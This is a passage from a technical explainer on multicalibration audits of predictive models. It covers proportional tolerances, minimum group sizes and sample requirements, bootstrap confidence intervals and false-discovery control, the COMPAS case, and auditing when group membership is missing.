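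This measure reflects the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, not its size. Tax and colleagues separate the two by multiplying the tolerance by a scale for each group. If the scale is 1 for every group, all groups have the same limit, and if it reflects the expected noise, the definition matches the measure of Guy and colleagues. The size of the miscalibration seems more relevant to whether a score means the same thing in two groups, because a tiny miscalibration in a huge group can be highly statistically significant but too small to affect a loan officer's decisions.

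### Proportional multicalibration

A fixed tolerance in percentage points allows larger relative errors when outcomes are rarer. With γ = 0.05, the score can be off by 10% of the outcome rate in a cell where that rate is 0.5, and by 50% in a cell where it is 0.1. In *Proportional Multicalibration*, La Cava, Lett and Wan (2022) raise this concern about medicine, where rates can differ greatly between groups. Suppose patients with a score of 0.1 have an actual rate of 5% in one group and 15% in another. The doctor then has the same reason as the loan officer in the earlier example to treat equal scores differently, even though the model is 0.05-multicalibrated.

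The property that the doctor misses is *sufficiency*, which requires equal outcome rates at equal scores:

For every score v and all groups G and H, Pr(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X ∈ G) = Pr(Y = 1 | f(X) = v, X ∈ H), meaning that among people with the same score, the probability that Y = 1 is the same in every group.

Sufficiency does not require the common rate to equal v. If 60% of the people who score 0.8 repay in both groups, the score satisfies sufficiency at that value but is not calibrated, and relabelling 0.8 as 0.6 would fix it. Exact calibration in every group implies sufficiency, while approximate calibration implies only approximate sufficiency. La Cava and colleagues measure the departure from sufficiency by the ratio of two groups' outcome rates. They call a model *ε-differentially calibrated* if the logarithm of this ratio is between −ε and ε for every pair of groups at every score.

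At a score of r, γ-multicalibration allows any outcome rate from r − γ to r + γ. In the worst case one group is at the top of this range and another at the bottom, so the log ratio can be as large as

ln((r + γ)/(r − γ)).

(La Cava and colleagues write α for γ here.) With γ = 0.05, the bound grows quickly as the score falls:

| Score r | Outcome rates allowed | Largest ratio | Largest log ratio |
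|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.85 to 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

At a score of 0.05 or below, there is no bound, because one group's rate could be zero. The calculation also assumes that nobody has been excluded, although the 2017 definition allows some people to be.

*Proportional multicalibration* makes the tolerance a share of the outcome rate:

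|E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ G] − v| ≤ α · E[Y | f(X) = v, X ∈ G].

With α = 0.1, the score can be off by 0.05 where the outcome rate is 0.5, but only by 0.01 where it is 0.1. The log ratio of two groups' outcome rates is then at most ln((1 + α)/(1 − α)), or about 0.20 for α = 0.1, whatever the score. La Cava and colleagues also prove that such a model satisfies ordinary multicalibration with a tolerance of α/(1 − α). The definition gives a slightly tighter tolerance of α, because the gap is at most α times the outcome rate, which is never more than 1.

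The new condition has the drawback of depending on which outcome is coded as 1. Suppose a lender gives some applicants a 95% chance of repaying and 90% of them repay. The error is less than 6% of the repayment rate. If default is coded as 1 instead, the forecast is 5% and the actual rate is 10%, so the error is 50%. Ordinary multicalibration treats the two codings alike. A lender who uses the proportional version should probably code default as 1, since it is the rarer and more expensive outcome. Very rare outcomes are also a problem, because even a tiny gap is a large proportion of the outcome rate. The correction algorithm of La Cava and colleagues skips cells whose outcome rate is below a chosen floor, which was 0.001 or 0.01 in their experiments.

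They first ran a simulation with 61 groups whose outcome rates ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and whose scores were off by at most 0.1. The proportional error was generally larger in the groups with lower rates, mostly because an error of 0.1 is 50% of a rate of 0.2 but only 12.5% of a rate of 0.8. The exception was a scenario in which they made the errors grow with the outcome rate.

The more informative test used MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency-department visits, to predict which patients the hospital would admit. The admission rate was 31% overall, but 10% for Hispanic or Latino women, 11% for Black women and 42% for white men. La Cava and colleagues trained logistic regressions and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They then adjusted the scores for either ordinary or proportional multicalibration, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. They repeated this on 100 random splits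 of the data, each time measuring errors on the held-out 20% of cases.

The proportional adjustment reduced the largest proportional error by 40% for logistic regression and 79% for random forests. It reduced the largest log ratio between groups by 27% for both, and it changed the models' ability to rank patients by less than 0.1%. For random forests, it also reduced the ordinary multicalibration error by 23%, compared with 19% for the ordinary adjustment.

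Ordinary multicalibration can limit proportional error if its tolerance γ is small enough, but the algorithm then makes many corrections that the proportional goal does not need. Keeping the error to 10% at an outcome rate of 0.1 requires γ = 0.01. The same limit then applies at a rate of 0.9, where an error of 0.09 would be within 10%. With logistic regression, the ordinary adjustment took a median of 376 updates to reach its best proportional error, 0.334, while the proportional adjustment reached 0.287 in 52 updates.

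An error of 0.287 is still large. In the worst cell, the score missed by 29% of the outcome rate, while even the loosest setting had a tolerance of 10%. Part of this error is probably due to chance, because the worst of many small cells in held-out data tends to look bad even for a good model.

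## The minimum group size set by the auditor

An auditor who tests a predictor for multicalibration usually leaves out groups below a *minimum group share*, p_min. The tolerance γ then applies only to groups G in the collection with Pr(X ∈ G) ≥ p_min.

With p_min = 5% and 100,000 applicants, a group must be calibrated separately only if it has at least 5,000 members. Members of a smaller group count only as part of the larger groups they belong to.

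Cherian and Candès treat this threshold as part of the formal definition and leave its value to the auditor. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, the definition itself allows groups of any size, but the theorems on learning a multicalibrated predictor assume that every group makes up at least a share γ of the population. (That γ is p_min, not the tolerance.)

### Luck in small groups

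A borrower who scores 0.8 either repays or defaults. In a group of one, the gap between score and outcome is therefore 0.2 or 0.8, and the group fails a tolerance of 0.05 either way. Larger groups have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose 20 applicants score 0.8 and each has an 80% chance of repaying. The observed repayment rate is within 0.05 of the score only if 15, 16 or 17 of them repay, which happens about 60% of the time, so an accurate score would still fail about 40% of the time.

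The problem gets worse if the auditor chooses groups after seeing the outcomes. Suppose there are 100 groups of ten people, and everyone has a score of 0.8 and a true 0.8 chance of repaying. In about three of these groups, half the members or fewer will repay. By picking those groups, the auditor can report an error of at least 0.3 even though every score is correct.

A minimum size alone does not prevent this kind of selection, because a group picked by its outcomes can be very large. The auditor also needs to fix the list of groups in advance.

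O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, show the effect of sample size with two samples, one of three people and one of a hundred, in which nobody has the outcome. The observed rate is 0% in both. A standard Bayesian estimate, which starts by treating every rate as equally likely, is (K + 1)/(N + 2) for K cases among N people. It gives 20% for the sample of three and about 1% for the sample of a hundred.

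### How many people a cell needs

For a single cell, the usual 95% margin of error is at most 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people in the cell. The 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 50%, the worst case. Setting the margin to 0.05 gives

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385.

Halving the margin requires four times as many people. If the score for a cell of 385 people is off by exactly 0.05, an audit would find a statistically significant error only about half the time. To detect such an error 80% of the time, an auditor needs about 785 people.

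An audit also has many cells. With 58 groups, as in Cherian and Candès's audit of COMPAS, and ten score bins, there are 580. If each had its own 95% margin, about 29 of them would miss the truth through luck alone. A simple way to cover all the cells at once starts from Hoeffding's inequality, by which the chance that a cell's observed rate is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Adding up this chance over the cells (a *union bound*) and keeping the total to 5% gives

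580 × 2e^(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(23,200)/0.005 ≈ 2,010.

If a group makes up 5% of the population and a bin holds a tenth of the group, only one record in 200 falls in that cell, so the auditor needs roughly 402,000 records. Cherian and Candès had 6,781 records. In their data, such a cell would contain about 34 defendants, and its margin would be about 0.17 even if it were the only cell in the audit.

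The figure of 402,000 is conservative because Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for outcomes varying less when the rate is close to 0 or 1, and the union bound doesn't account for overlapping groups, whose errors tend to occur together. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the normal approximation, while still allowing for 580 cells, lowers the requirement from 2,010 to about 1,540 people per cell. If the outcome rate in the cell is around 10%, about 555 people are enough, which still means 111,000 records for a group of 5%.

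The number of records an audit needs depends mostly on the size of the smallest group. Futami and Ishida note that the number of groups enters the estimation error only through its logarithm. In the calculation above, 5,800 groups in place of 58 would raise the requirement from 2,010 people per cell to about 2,930. Halving the size of the smallest group, by contrast, doubles the number of records needed. Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, prove that this dependence on group size is unavoidable for an audit to be reliable in every cell it covers.

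### The cut-off inside each group

The binned version of the 2017 definition, (α, λ)-multicalibration, sets a second threshold by exempting cells with fewer than αλ|S| members of a group S. If α = λ = 0.1 and the group is 5% of the population, it exempts cells containing less than 0.05% of the population.

Such a group has 5,000 members out of 100,000 applicants, and cells with fewer than 50 people do not count. Suppose only 40 members of the group score above 0.9. The lender could be quite wrong about them without violating the condition. If the lender requires a repayment probability of at least 6/7, these 40 may be nearly all the members who get a loan.

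The cut-off is also too low to prevent chance from misleading the auditor. A cell with 50 people has a margin of error of about 0.14, which is larger than the tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the margin to about 0.05 takes 385 people, and a cell at the cut-off would have that many only if the dataset had 770,000 records.

Shabat and colleagues make this threshold explicit by counting a cell only if the group is at least a share γ of the population and the cell is at least a share ψ of the group. This is clearer, but an auditor has to take the number of bins into account when choosing ψ. With ten bins and ψ = 0.1, nine bins could each hold 9.9% of the group, and the condition would exclude 89% of the group. The product αλ avoids this by keeping the excluded share below α.

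### A threshold can decide the verdict

In the earlier example, 1,000 applicants all score 0.6. The score is right for the four groups defined by one attribute, each half of the population, but off by 0.2 in the four intersections, each a quarter. An audit with p_min = 30% checks only the four larger groups, so the predictor passes at any tolerance. Lowering p_min to 20%, with the same predictor, data and list of groups, adds the intersections to the audit, and the predictor then fails at any tolerance below 0.2.

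Calibration in a larger group only loosely limits the errors in an excluded subgroup. Suppose a cell of 1,000 people meets a tolerance of 0.05, and 100 of them belong to an intersection below the minimum size. If the scores of the other 900 are exactly right on average, the average error among the 100 can be as large as 0.5. If the other 900 have errors in the opposite direction, it can be even larger.

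### Who falls below it

Members of minorities are more likely to be in groups too small to meet the minimum. O'Neill and Costello divided the people in Adult, a widely used data set drawn from US census records, into groups with identical values on every variable. Of the non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. Only 25% of non-white people were in groups of at least 100, compared with 75% of white people. Most auditors would use a coarser partition, so the percentages would differ with fewer attributes, but the pattern should persist because dividing a small group leaves smaller pieces than dividing a large one.

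Combining a few attributes can produce a group smaller than the auditor's minimum. Suppose p_min is 5% and a minority makes up 12% of the population. If half of its members are women, and a third of those women are under 30, then the women are 6% of the population and the young women are 2%. The auditor would check the minority as a whole and its women, but not its young women, even though intersectional audits are meant to protect groups like this.

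The number of groups grows quickly as the minimum size falls. With ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which a group can require, exclude or leave open, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups. If each attribute splits the population in half independently of the others, a group defined by four attributes contains 6.25% of the population and a group defined by five contains about 3.1%. A minimum size of 5% then covers 4,521 groups, less than 8% of the total. Real attributes rarely split a population so evenly, and requiring a rare attribute shrinks a group faster. O'Neill and Costello observe that implementations seldom use more than two or three protected variables.

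In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) had the same difficulty when they audited clinical risk models on synthetic patients. They generated 12,000 patients for each disease and divided them into 78 cells by 15 attributes and three intersections of attributes. The median cell had 308 patients in the held-out data, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

### Weighting errors by group size

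Many recent papers set no minimum group size and instead weight errors so that small groups count for less. Among the results compared in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration*, only the 2017 entry has a minimum group size.

The weighting is convenient because it matches the accuracy a random sample can provide. The 2017 algorithm estimates how many people in a set have Y = 1, to within a fixed share of the whole population. Suppose that share is 0.25%, or 250 people out of 100,000. An error of 250 is five percentage points in a group of 5,000, but 50 points in a group of 500, which makes the estimate nearly worthless. A minimum size keeps the error small relative to the group, whereas weighting allows any error that is small relative to the population.

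But a small weighted error can conceal a large error in a small group. If a group is 2% of the population and all its members fall in one bin, a limit of 0.01 on the weighted error allows their average score to be off by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5. A lender could give everyone in the group a score of 0.4 when 90% of them repay. If the group is smaller than 1% of the population, no error can exceed the limit, because a score can't be off by more than 1. A weighted tolerance therefore imposes a minimum group size even if the auditor hasn't set one.

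Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao (2023), in *A Unifying Perspective on Multicalibration*, call this a shortcoming of existing definitions, because a predictor can be certified as multicalibrated and still be badly calibrated for minorities. They propose two remedies. One is to apply the tolerance within each protected group, as the 2017 definition does, and to sample each group directly. For the example group of 5%, the auditor would then need 20,100 members of the group and would not need the other 382,000 records. This works for a hospital or a survey that can recruit more people, but a lender with a fixed file of past loans may have no more members of the group to sample.

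The second remedy needs no special samples. It limits the weighted error for each group S to ε√Pr(X ∈ S), so the limit falls as the group gets smaller, but more slowly than the group's share, Pr(X ∈ S). Dividing by that share gives a limit of ε/√Pr(X ∈ S) on the average error within the group. The table compares the rules for groups whose members all fall in one bin.

| Group's share of the population | Fixed γ = 0.05, p_min = 5% | Weighted error of at most 0.01 | Square-root rule, ε = 0.01 |
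|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.045 |
| 2% | no limit | 0.5 | 0.071 |
| 1% | no limit | no limit | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | no limit | no limit | 0.32 |

If a cell holds only a tenth of its group, the weighted and square-root rules allow ten times as much error in it. The square-root rule then permits an error of 0.71 in such a cell of a 2% group, so it guarantees very little there.

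The square root is a natural choice statistically. In a random sample of n people, the standard deviation of a group's observed rate is at most 0.5/√(n × Pr(X ∈ S)). For n = 2,500, this bound is 0.01/√Pr(X ∈ S), which matches the limits in the last column. The rule therefore allows each group an error proportional to the noise in its data. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that a learner can meet the rule with only about 1/ε times as many records as the best known figure for the ordinary weighted tolerance.

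The looser limit may not be fair, since a wrong score harms a young woman from a small minority no less because the lender has few records of people like her. The limit reflects what the lender can know, and an auditor who uses it should probably say so. Plain weighting has a better moral argument, at least for someone who cares about total error, because an error of 0.5 for 2% of people adds up to the same amount as an error of 0.01 for everyone. Most people who want a fairness criterion would not treat those two cases as equal, though, because in the first case one group bears all the error.

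### Wide intervals instead of exclusion

An auditor can also keep every group and report how uncertain each result is. Suppose 30 people in a small group score 0.7 and 18 of them repay. The repayment rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 42% to 78%, so the score could be as much as 28 points too high or 8 points too low. The auditor learns little from this result, but the audit still includes the group and is open about the uncertainty.

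Even a small group can sometimes show that a score is wrong. Suppose 20 people score 0.9 and only 8 repay. If the score were right, the probability of 8 or fewer repaying would be less than one in ten million, and the result would still be extremely unlikely after allowing for the number of cells checked, here 580. An auditor who excluded groups of fewer than 385 people would miss it.

Cherian and Candès take this approach. Their audit estimates margins by resampling the data and can give a bound for any group. A single margin wide enough for the smallest groups would be too wide to be useful for all the others, so they add a size threshold of their own. Every group stays in the audit, but those above the threshold get narrower intervals. In their demonstration, this change made the bounds usable for many more groups but slightly looser for the very largest.

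Readers may take "no significant error" to mean "no error". Roy and colleagues point out that a clean result has at least three possible explanations: there is no disparity, the audit covered the wrong features, or the group was too small. They recommend publishing the smallest disparity the audit could have detected for each attribute. In their audit of synthetic data, which mostly tested equalised odds, the largest difference in error rates between age groups averaged 0.113 and was not significant for any of 16 diseases. The smallest difference the audit could reliably detect by age was about 0.33, so the result is little help in judging whether the model treats age groups alike. For 12 of the 15 attributes, the observed difference was below the detectable minimum.

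O'Neill and Costello set no minimum size. Their method makes yes-or-no predictions and requires each one to be statistically consistent with the evidence for every group a person belongs to. This avoids a sharp cut-off, but almost any prediction is consistent with the evidence for a very small group. In practice, such a group still gets the prediction that suits the larger groups that contain it.

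### Choosing the threshold

The number of records limits how low p_min can sensibly be, and the tolerance and the bins matter almost as much. For example, a lender might have 50,000 past loans and audit 58 groups. The calculation for this lender uses the same conservative bound as before and assumes each group is spread evenly over the bins.

| Tolerance γ | Bins | People needed per cell | Smallest group the audit can cover |
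|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 2,010 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 503 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 468 | 4.7% |

With the strictest settings, the audit covers hardly any groups smaller than all men or all women. The loosest settings extend it to groups of about 5%, but they allow the repayment rate among people with a score of 0.8 to be anywhere from 70% to 90%, and errors can cancel out more easily within the wider bins. An auditor mainly worried about small intersections should probably accept the looser tolerance, since a strict one would leave those groups out of the audit.

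The auditor should consider which groups are of most concern before calculating the minimum size the data can support. If a group that has faced discrimination in lending makes up 2% of applicants, the auditor can collect more records from it, use fewer bins or report a wide interval. Raising p_min to 5% because the data are thin would leave the group without a result and might suggest that the model had passed for everyone. For the same reason, the auditor should list the excluded groups and their sizes.

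The auditor should state the threshold before seeing any results, because someone who has seen them can pick a threshold that gives the verdict they want. In the example with four intersections of 25% each, a lender who wants to pass can set the minimum at 26%, which excludes all four. An opponent of the lender can lower the minimum until some group of ten people fails by chance. Fixing the threshold in advance, along with the tolerance, the bins and the list of groups, prevents both.

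Honest auditors need this protection too. Roy and colleagues found the largest differences in their three intersections. Between combinations of race and insurance, the difference in error rates averaged 0.70, more than for any single attribute. But the smallest cells had only 30 to 45 patients, and the audit plan had not set a minimum cell size, so the team did not test these differences or count them as findings. If the team had picked a minimum after seeing the results, it would have been deciding whether its most striking result counted.

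## How an auditor tests a model for multicalibration

To test a model for multicalibration, an auditor needs a table of people who were not in its training data, with each person's score, outcome and group memberships. The people must be new to the model because a flexible model can partly memorise its training outcomes, which would make it look better calibrated than it is. Cherian and Candès call such a table an audit trail and use it to compute a range of plausible errors for every cell. The auditor does not need to see the model's internals, so a lender can be audited without disclosing how its model works.

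### The gap in each cell

The method works for many fairness measures. The auditor chooses a quantity L to record for each person and a target, and the *disparity* of a group is its average L minus the target. For multicalibration, L is the outcome minus the score, Y − f(X), and the target is 0. The auditor then forms a cell for each combination of group and score. A cell's disparity is its outcome rate minus its score, so a negative disparity means that the score is too high.

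Suppose a lender has 10,000 held-out loans, two groups and two scores. The last column gives approximate joint 95% confidence intervals from the method described below.

| Cell | Loans | Share repaid | Gap | Interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score 0.8 | 4,000 | 81% | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 |
| Group A, score 0.2 | 3,500 | 19% | −0.01 | −0.027 to 0.007 |
| Group B, score 0.8 | 500 | 74% | −0.06 | −0.106 to −0.014 |
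| Group B, score 0.2 | 2,000 | 23% | 0.03 | 0.007 to 0.053 |

The largest gap, 0.06, probably overstates the model's error, because noise tends to inflate the largest of many gaps, as with the small cells discussed earlier. In Roy and colleagues' synthetic clinical data, the error in each patient group's worst bin averaged 0.341, about five times the error averaged over bins. The median group had only about 30 held-out patients per bin, so chance alone could produce large gaps in some bins. Roy and colleagues reported these figures without intervals, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.341 is due to chance. The choice between bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of patients mattered much less, changing the average error only from 0.069 to 0.076.

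### Intervals that hold for every cell at once

Cherian and Candès estimate the effect of chance with the *bootstrap*, which treats the audit trail as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw 10,000 loans at random from the 10,000 in the table, putting each one back after drawing it. Some loans appear several times and others not at all.
2. Recompute the gap in every cell and note how far it has moved from the original gap.
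3. Rescale each movement to allow for the size of the cell, and keep only the largest one across all the cells.
4. Repeat this several hundred times (500 in their experiments), and find the value t\* that the largest movement stays below in 95% of the repetitions.

Because t\* comes from the largest movement anywhere in the table, all the intervals should contain their true gaps at once in about 95% of audits. In the example, a separate 95% interval for group B's 500 high scorers would extend 0.038 on each side of the estimated gap. The joint interval extends 0.046, so covering all four cells makes it only modestly wider. Unlike a union bound, the bootstrap also accounts for overlap between groups, because the gaps of overlapping groups move together in each new sample.

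The bound on γ for a group is the largest absolute value in any of its intervals, which is 0.027 for group A and 0.106 for group B. With a tolerance of 0.05, the auditor can conclude that group A passes. Group B is undecided, because its interval from −0.106 to −0.014 includes gaps both smaller and larger than 0.05 in absolute value. With a tolerance of 0.01, group B would fail, because every gap in that interval is larger than 0.01 in absolute value.

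The 95% is a large-sample guarantee. In simulations with a nominal level of 90%, all the intervals held at once in 81% to 87% of trials with 100 or 200 records, and in 88% to 91% with 1,600. Those trials used performance measures other than calibration, and an audit with hundreds of small cells may well need more data for the guarantee to be accurate.

### What the size threshold does

The rescaling in step 3 keeps the smallest cells, whose gaps move the most, from setting the width of every interval. Cherian and Candès first tried multiplying each movement by the square of the cell's share of the records. This makes the bootstrap stable, but the interval's half-width becomes t\*/p² for a cell with share p, so the interval is useless for all but the largest cells.

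Their improved version has a threshold, p_\*. In its recommended form, which uses one standard deviation σ for all cells, the half-width is

t\* · σ · max(p, p_\*)^(3/2) / p².

Above the threshold this simplifies to t\* · σ/√p, the usual dependence on sample size. Below it, halving a cell's share of the records makes its interval four times as wide. Suppose p_\* is 1% and a cell with that share has a half-width of 0.1. A cell with 4% of the records then has a half-width of 0.05, and one with 0.5% has a half-width of 0.4. At 0.3% the half-width is more than 1, so the auditor learns nothing from it.

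Unlike a minimum group size, p_\* lets the auditor ask about a small cell, though the answer may be useless. The threshold also applies to cells. A group with 5% of the population, spread over ten score bins, has cells of about 0.5%, so an auditor who wants narrow intervals for that group must set p_\* near 0.5%, not 5%. Setting it very low would bring back the original problem, in which tiny cells produce the largest movements.

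In one simulation with 400 records, an auditor using the unscaled intervals could confirm good performance in 15% of the groups that truly had it. With rescaling and p_\* = 1%, this rose to 43%.

### Certifying and flagging

An auditor may want to assure the public that a model treats a group well, or to draw attention to a group it treats badly. Cherian and Candès call the first *certifying* and the second *flagging*, and they hold the two to different standards because a false assurance usually does more damage than a false alarm.

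To certify a group, the auditor first assumes that its gap is at least γ in some cell, and issues the certificate only if the data rule this out at every score. The method limits the chance of issuing any false certificates in the whole audit, for example to 5%. The joint intervals do this automatically, as with group A above. Another version gives only a yes or no for a fixed tolerance, which is less informative but can be faster for some very large collections.

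To flag a cell, the auditor starts from the opposite assumption, or *null hypothesis*, that the gap is within the tolerance:

|E[Y − f(X) | cell]| ≤ γ.

The June 2023 version of the paper prints this inequality the wrong way round for multicalibration, so rejecting the hypothesis would be evidence of good calibration. This is evidently a slip, because the inequality is the right way round in the corresponding hypothesis for equalised odds, a few paragraphs later. The paper also allows the auditor to add some slack to γ, so that only clear violations count.

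The auditor then computes a p-value for each cell, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the true gap were equal to the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 in the example, the p-values are about 0.005 and 0.017 for group B's two cells and 0.5 for each of group A's. The auditor uses the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* to decide which cells to flag. This means ranking the m p-values from smallest to largest, comparing the k-th with a threshold of kα/m, and flagging every cell up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. With α = 5% and four cells, the first two thresholds are 0.0125 and 0.025, so the auditor flags both of group B's cells. A stricter rule that guarded against even one false flag could apply the 0.0125 threshold to every cell, and would miss the cell with a p-value of 0.017.

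The procedure controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of flags that are wrong. An auditor who sets it at 10% and raises 20 flags should expect at most about two false alarms. For multicalibration, the rate applies to cells, but the paper flags a whole group if any of its cells is flagged. Suppose an audit flags nine cells in group B correctly and one cell in group C by mistake. Only 10% of the cells are wrongly flagged, but half of the groups are, so an auditor should name the flagged cells.

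The proof also assumes either that groups do not overlap or that L is always 0 or 1, whereas a multicalibration audit usually has overlapping groups and values of L such as 0.2 or −0.8. Cherian and Candès expect the guarantee to hold even when these assumptions fail. In 1,000 trials on census income data, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit, even for two tasks that did not meet the assumptions, though neither task involved calibration.

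### The COMPAS audit

Their main demonstration of flagging uses COMPAS, the tool at the centre of a 2016 dispute over racial bias in predicting reoffending. The data, which the news organisation ProPublica obtained, cover 6,781 people. Cherian and Candès treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as "high-risk", and counted a high-risk person who did not reoffend within two years as a false positive. They used the 58 subgroups described earlier (a later passage in the paper gives the number as 48) and flagged those whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above the average, with the false discovery rate set at 10%.

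Among African-American defendants, the audit mainly flagged the younger ones. It also flagged nearly every subgroup under 25, which suggests that comparing defendants by race alone would have missed much of the pattern.

This audit tests error rates, so it is closer to equalised odds than to multicalibration. A second analysis measures the share of defendants rated high-risk who reoffended. It is closer to calibration because it compares outcomes among people with the same rating. With 90% confidence, this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American than for white defendants. The audit also flagged three overlapping subgroups whose share was at least five points below average: women, women under 25, and white women under 25. A high-risk rating therefore overstated these women's risk of reoffending relative to other defendants with the same rating.

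Even that does not test for multicalibration, because it groups all scores from 5 to 10 together. A COMPAS score of 7 also does not mean a 70% probability of reoffending, so an auditor would first have to decide what probability each score stands for.

### When there are too many groups to list

Step 3 of the bootstrap requires finding the largest movement over all cells. Combinations of four out of 20 yes-or-no attributes can define 77,520 groups, which gives 775,200 cells with ten bins. Five hundred repetitions then require about 388 million averages, which a computer can calculate. But groups can also be defined by *halfspaces*, rules that include everyone for whom a weighted sum of 20 numerical facts exceeds a cut-off. Halfspaces can divide 10,000 people in more than 10⁶⁰ ways, too many for any computer to check.

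The auditor must then search for the worst group without listing the candidates. To do this, the auditor looks for a rule that uses people's recorded facts to pick out those for whom Y − f(X) is positive on average, or those for whom it is negative. This is a learning problem like training a model to predict outcomes, except that the target is Y − f(X) instead of Y.

Searching for a miscalibrated group can be very hard. As Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) recount in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, Kearns and colleagues showed that auditing parity rules over rich collections of groups is as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding the best rule in a class when no rule fits perfectly. Efficient methods exist for some special cases. If the features follow a normal distribution and the groups are halfspaces whose boundaries pass through the centre of the data, an auditor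 can efficiently get close to the worst group. For halfspaces in general, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee, even with normally distributed features. These results are about parity rules, but the search for a miscalibrated group has the same form.

This makes flagging a group with a large gap much easier than certifying that no such group exists. If a search turns up a group with a large gap, the auditor can check that group on new data, however the search found it. If the search finds nothing, it may have missed the worst group. Cherian and Candès suggest splitting the audit trail in two. The auditor uses one part to grow a decision tree whose branches define a short list of groups, and the other part to decide which of those groups to flag.

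*A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) presents an "unfairness tree" that performs such a search for clinical risk models. At each step, the tree finds the patient characteristic along which predictions and outcomes diverge most, and splits the patients only if the divergence is statistically significant. With 1,000 simulated patients and a perfectly calibrated model, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With strong miscalibration, the tree detected a problem 94% of the time.

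They then applied the tree to six models of 30-day mortality, using 30,510 heart-attack patients from the GUSTO-I trial. The models had similar accuracy and were generally well calibrated overall. But for the most detailed logistic model, the tree found a subgroup of 5,013 patients who died more often than predicted. These patients were outside the United States and had prolonged time to relief and no earlier cardiovascular disease. The tree also found an American subgroup of 5,993 patients who died less often than predicted.

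Neher and Wolfson call their estimates exploratory. A search picks groups partly because chance has made their gaps look large, so the gaps tend to shrink in new data. Neher and Wolfson held back a fifth of the patients to check for this, and the pattern of gaps mostly reappeared. The tree also averages each group's error across all scores, so it tests something closer to multiaccuracy and could miss errors that cancel out.

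### Distances that no sample can measure

An auditor might measure a model's *distance to multicalibration* instead of the size of its gaps. This distance is the average difference in score between the model and the nearest perfectly multicalibrated predictor, so it seems a natural measure of how much repair the model needs. *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* (Derhake, Devic and colleagues, 2026) proves that in some cases no finite amount of data is enough to estimate this distance.

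The example has three equally common types of people. The first group contains types 1 and 2, the second contains types 2 and 3, and everyone has a score of 0.5. The true chances are 0.8 for type 1, 0.2 for type 2 and 0.8 + α for type 3, where α is zero or a small positive number.

If α = 0, both groups have an outcome rate of 0.5, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated and its distance is 0. If α = 0.000001, the groups' averages are 0.5 and 0.5000005. A predictor can be perfectly calibrated on each group in only two ways, either by giving both types their true chances or by giving both the group's average. Type 2 belongs to both groups and cannot be given both averages, so the only perfectly multicalibrated predictor left is the one that gives every type its true chance. Its scores all differ from the model's by about 0.3, so the distance jumps from 0 to about 0.3. The auditor cannot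 tell which distance is right, because no sample can show whether α is exactly zero.

The ordinary definition with a tolerance does not have this problem. In the second case the largest gap is 0.0000005, so any sensible auditor would pass the model. The example is therefore an objection only to this particular distance and does not affect the audit of γ.

Derhake and colleagues repair the measure by also requiring calibration on all intersections of the groups. In the example, type 2 becomes a group of its own, and the distance is 0.3 when α = 0 and barely changes when α is slightly larger. They show that smoothing out the jumps in the original distance gives the same measure.

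Estimating the repaired distance can still take a very large number of records. With k overlapping groups, the intersections can divide the population into nearly 2^k pieces. Suppose everyone scores 0.5 and each piece appears in the data at most once. The auditor cannot tell whether every person has a 50% chance of the outcome, or whether everyone in half the pieces is certain to have it and everyone in the other half is certain not to. The distance is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The number of records needed to tell the cases apart grows roughly like 2^(k/2), which is on the order of a million for 40 groups.

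With only a few groups and enough people in each piece, estimation is feasible, but the proven bounds are loose. For four pieces and an estimate of 0.0025, the upper bound on the distance is about 0.4 even with abundant data. An auditor who needs a quick verdict is probably better off using the gaps in the cells.

### When group membership is missing

Many lenders and hospitals do not record race or sex, sometimes because the law or privacy rules discourage it. An auditor can still bound a group's calibration error by measuring the error on a proxy group and adding an allowance for the proxy's mistakes. To learn how often the proxy is wrong, the auditor needs a second data set with both the facts the proxy uses and the true group memberships. This data set does not have to contain outcomes.

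Bharti and colleagues tried this on 127,118 chest X-rays, with models that predict fluid around the lungs. They withheld the patients' race and sex and trained proxies to infer both from the images. The proxy for white patients misclassified 9.2% of people, and the proxy for Black women misclassified about 2%. For one decision tree, the upper bound on the worst group's error was 0.42. This is a clear warning, but a high upper bound does not prove that any group is badly calibrated.

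For two other models, the error on the proxy groups was only about 0.03, but the bounds on the error for the true groups were 0.11 and 0.12. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from not knowing who belonged to which group, so improving the model could do little to reduce it.

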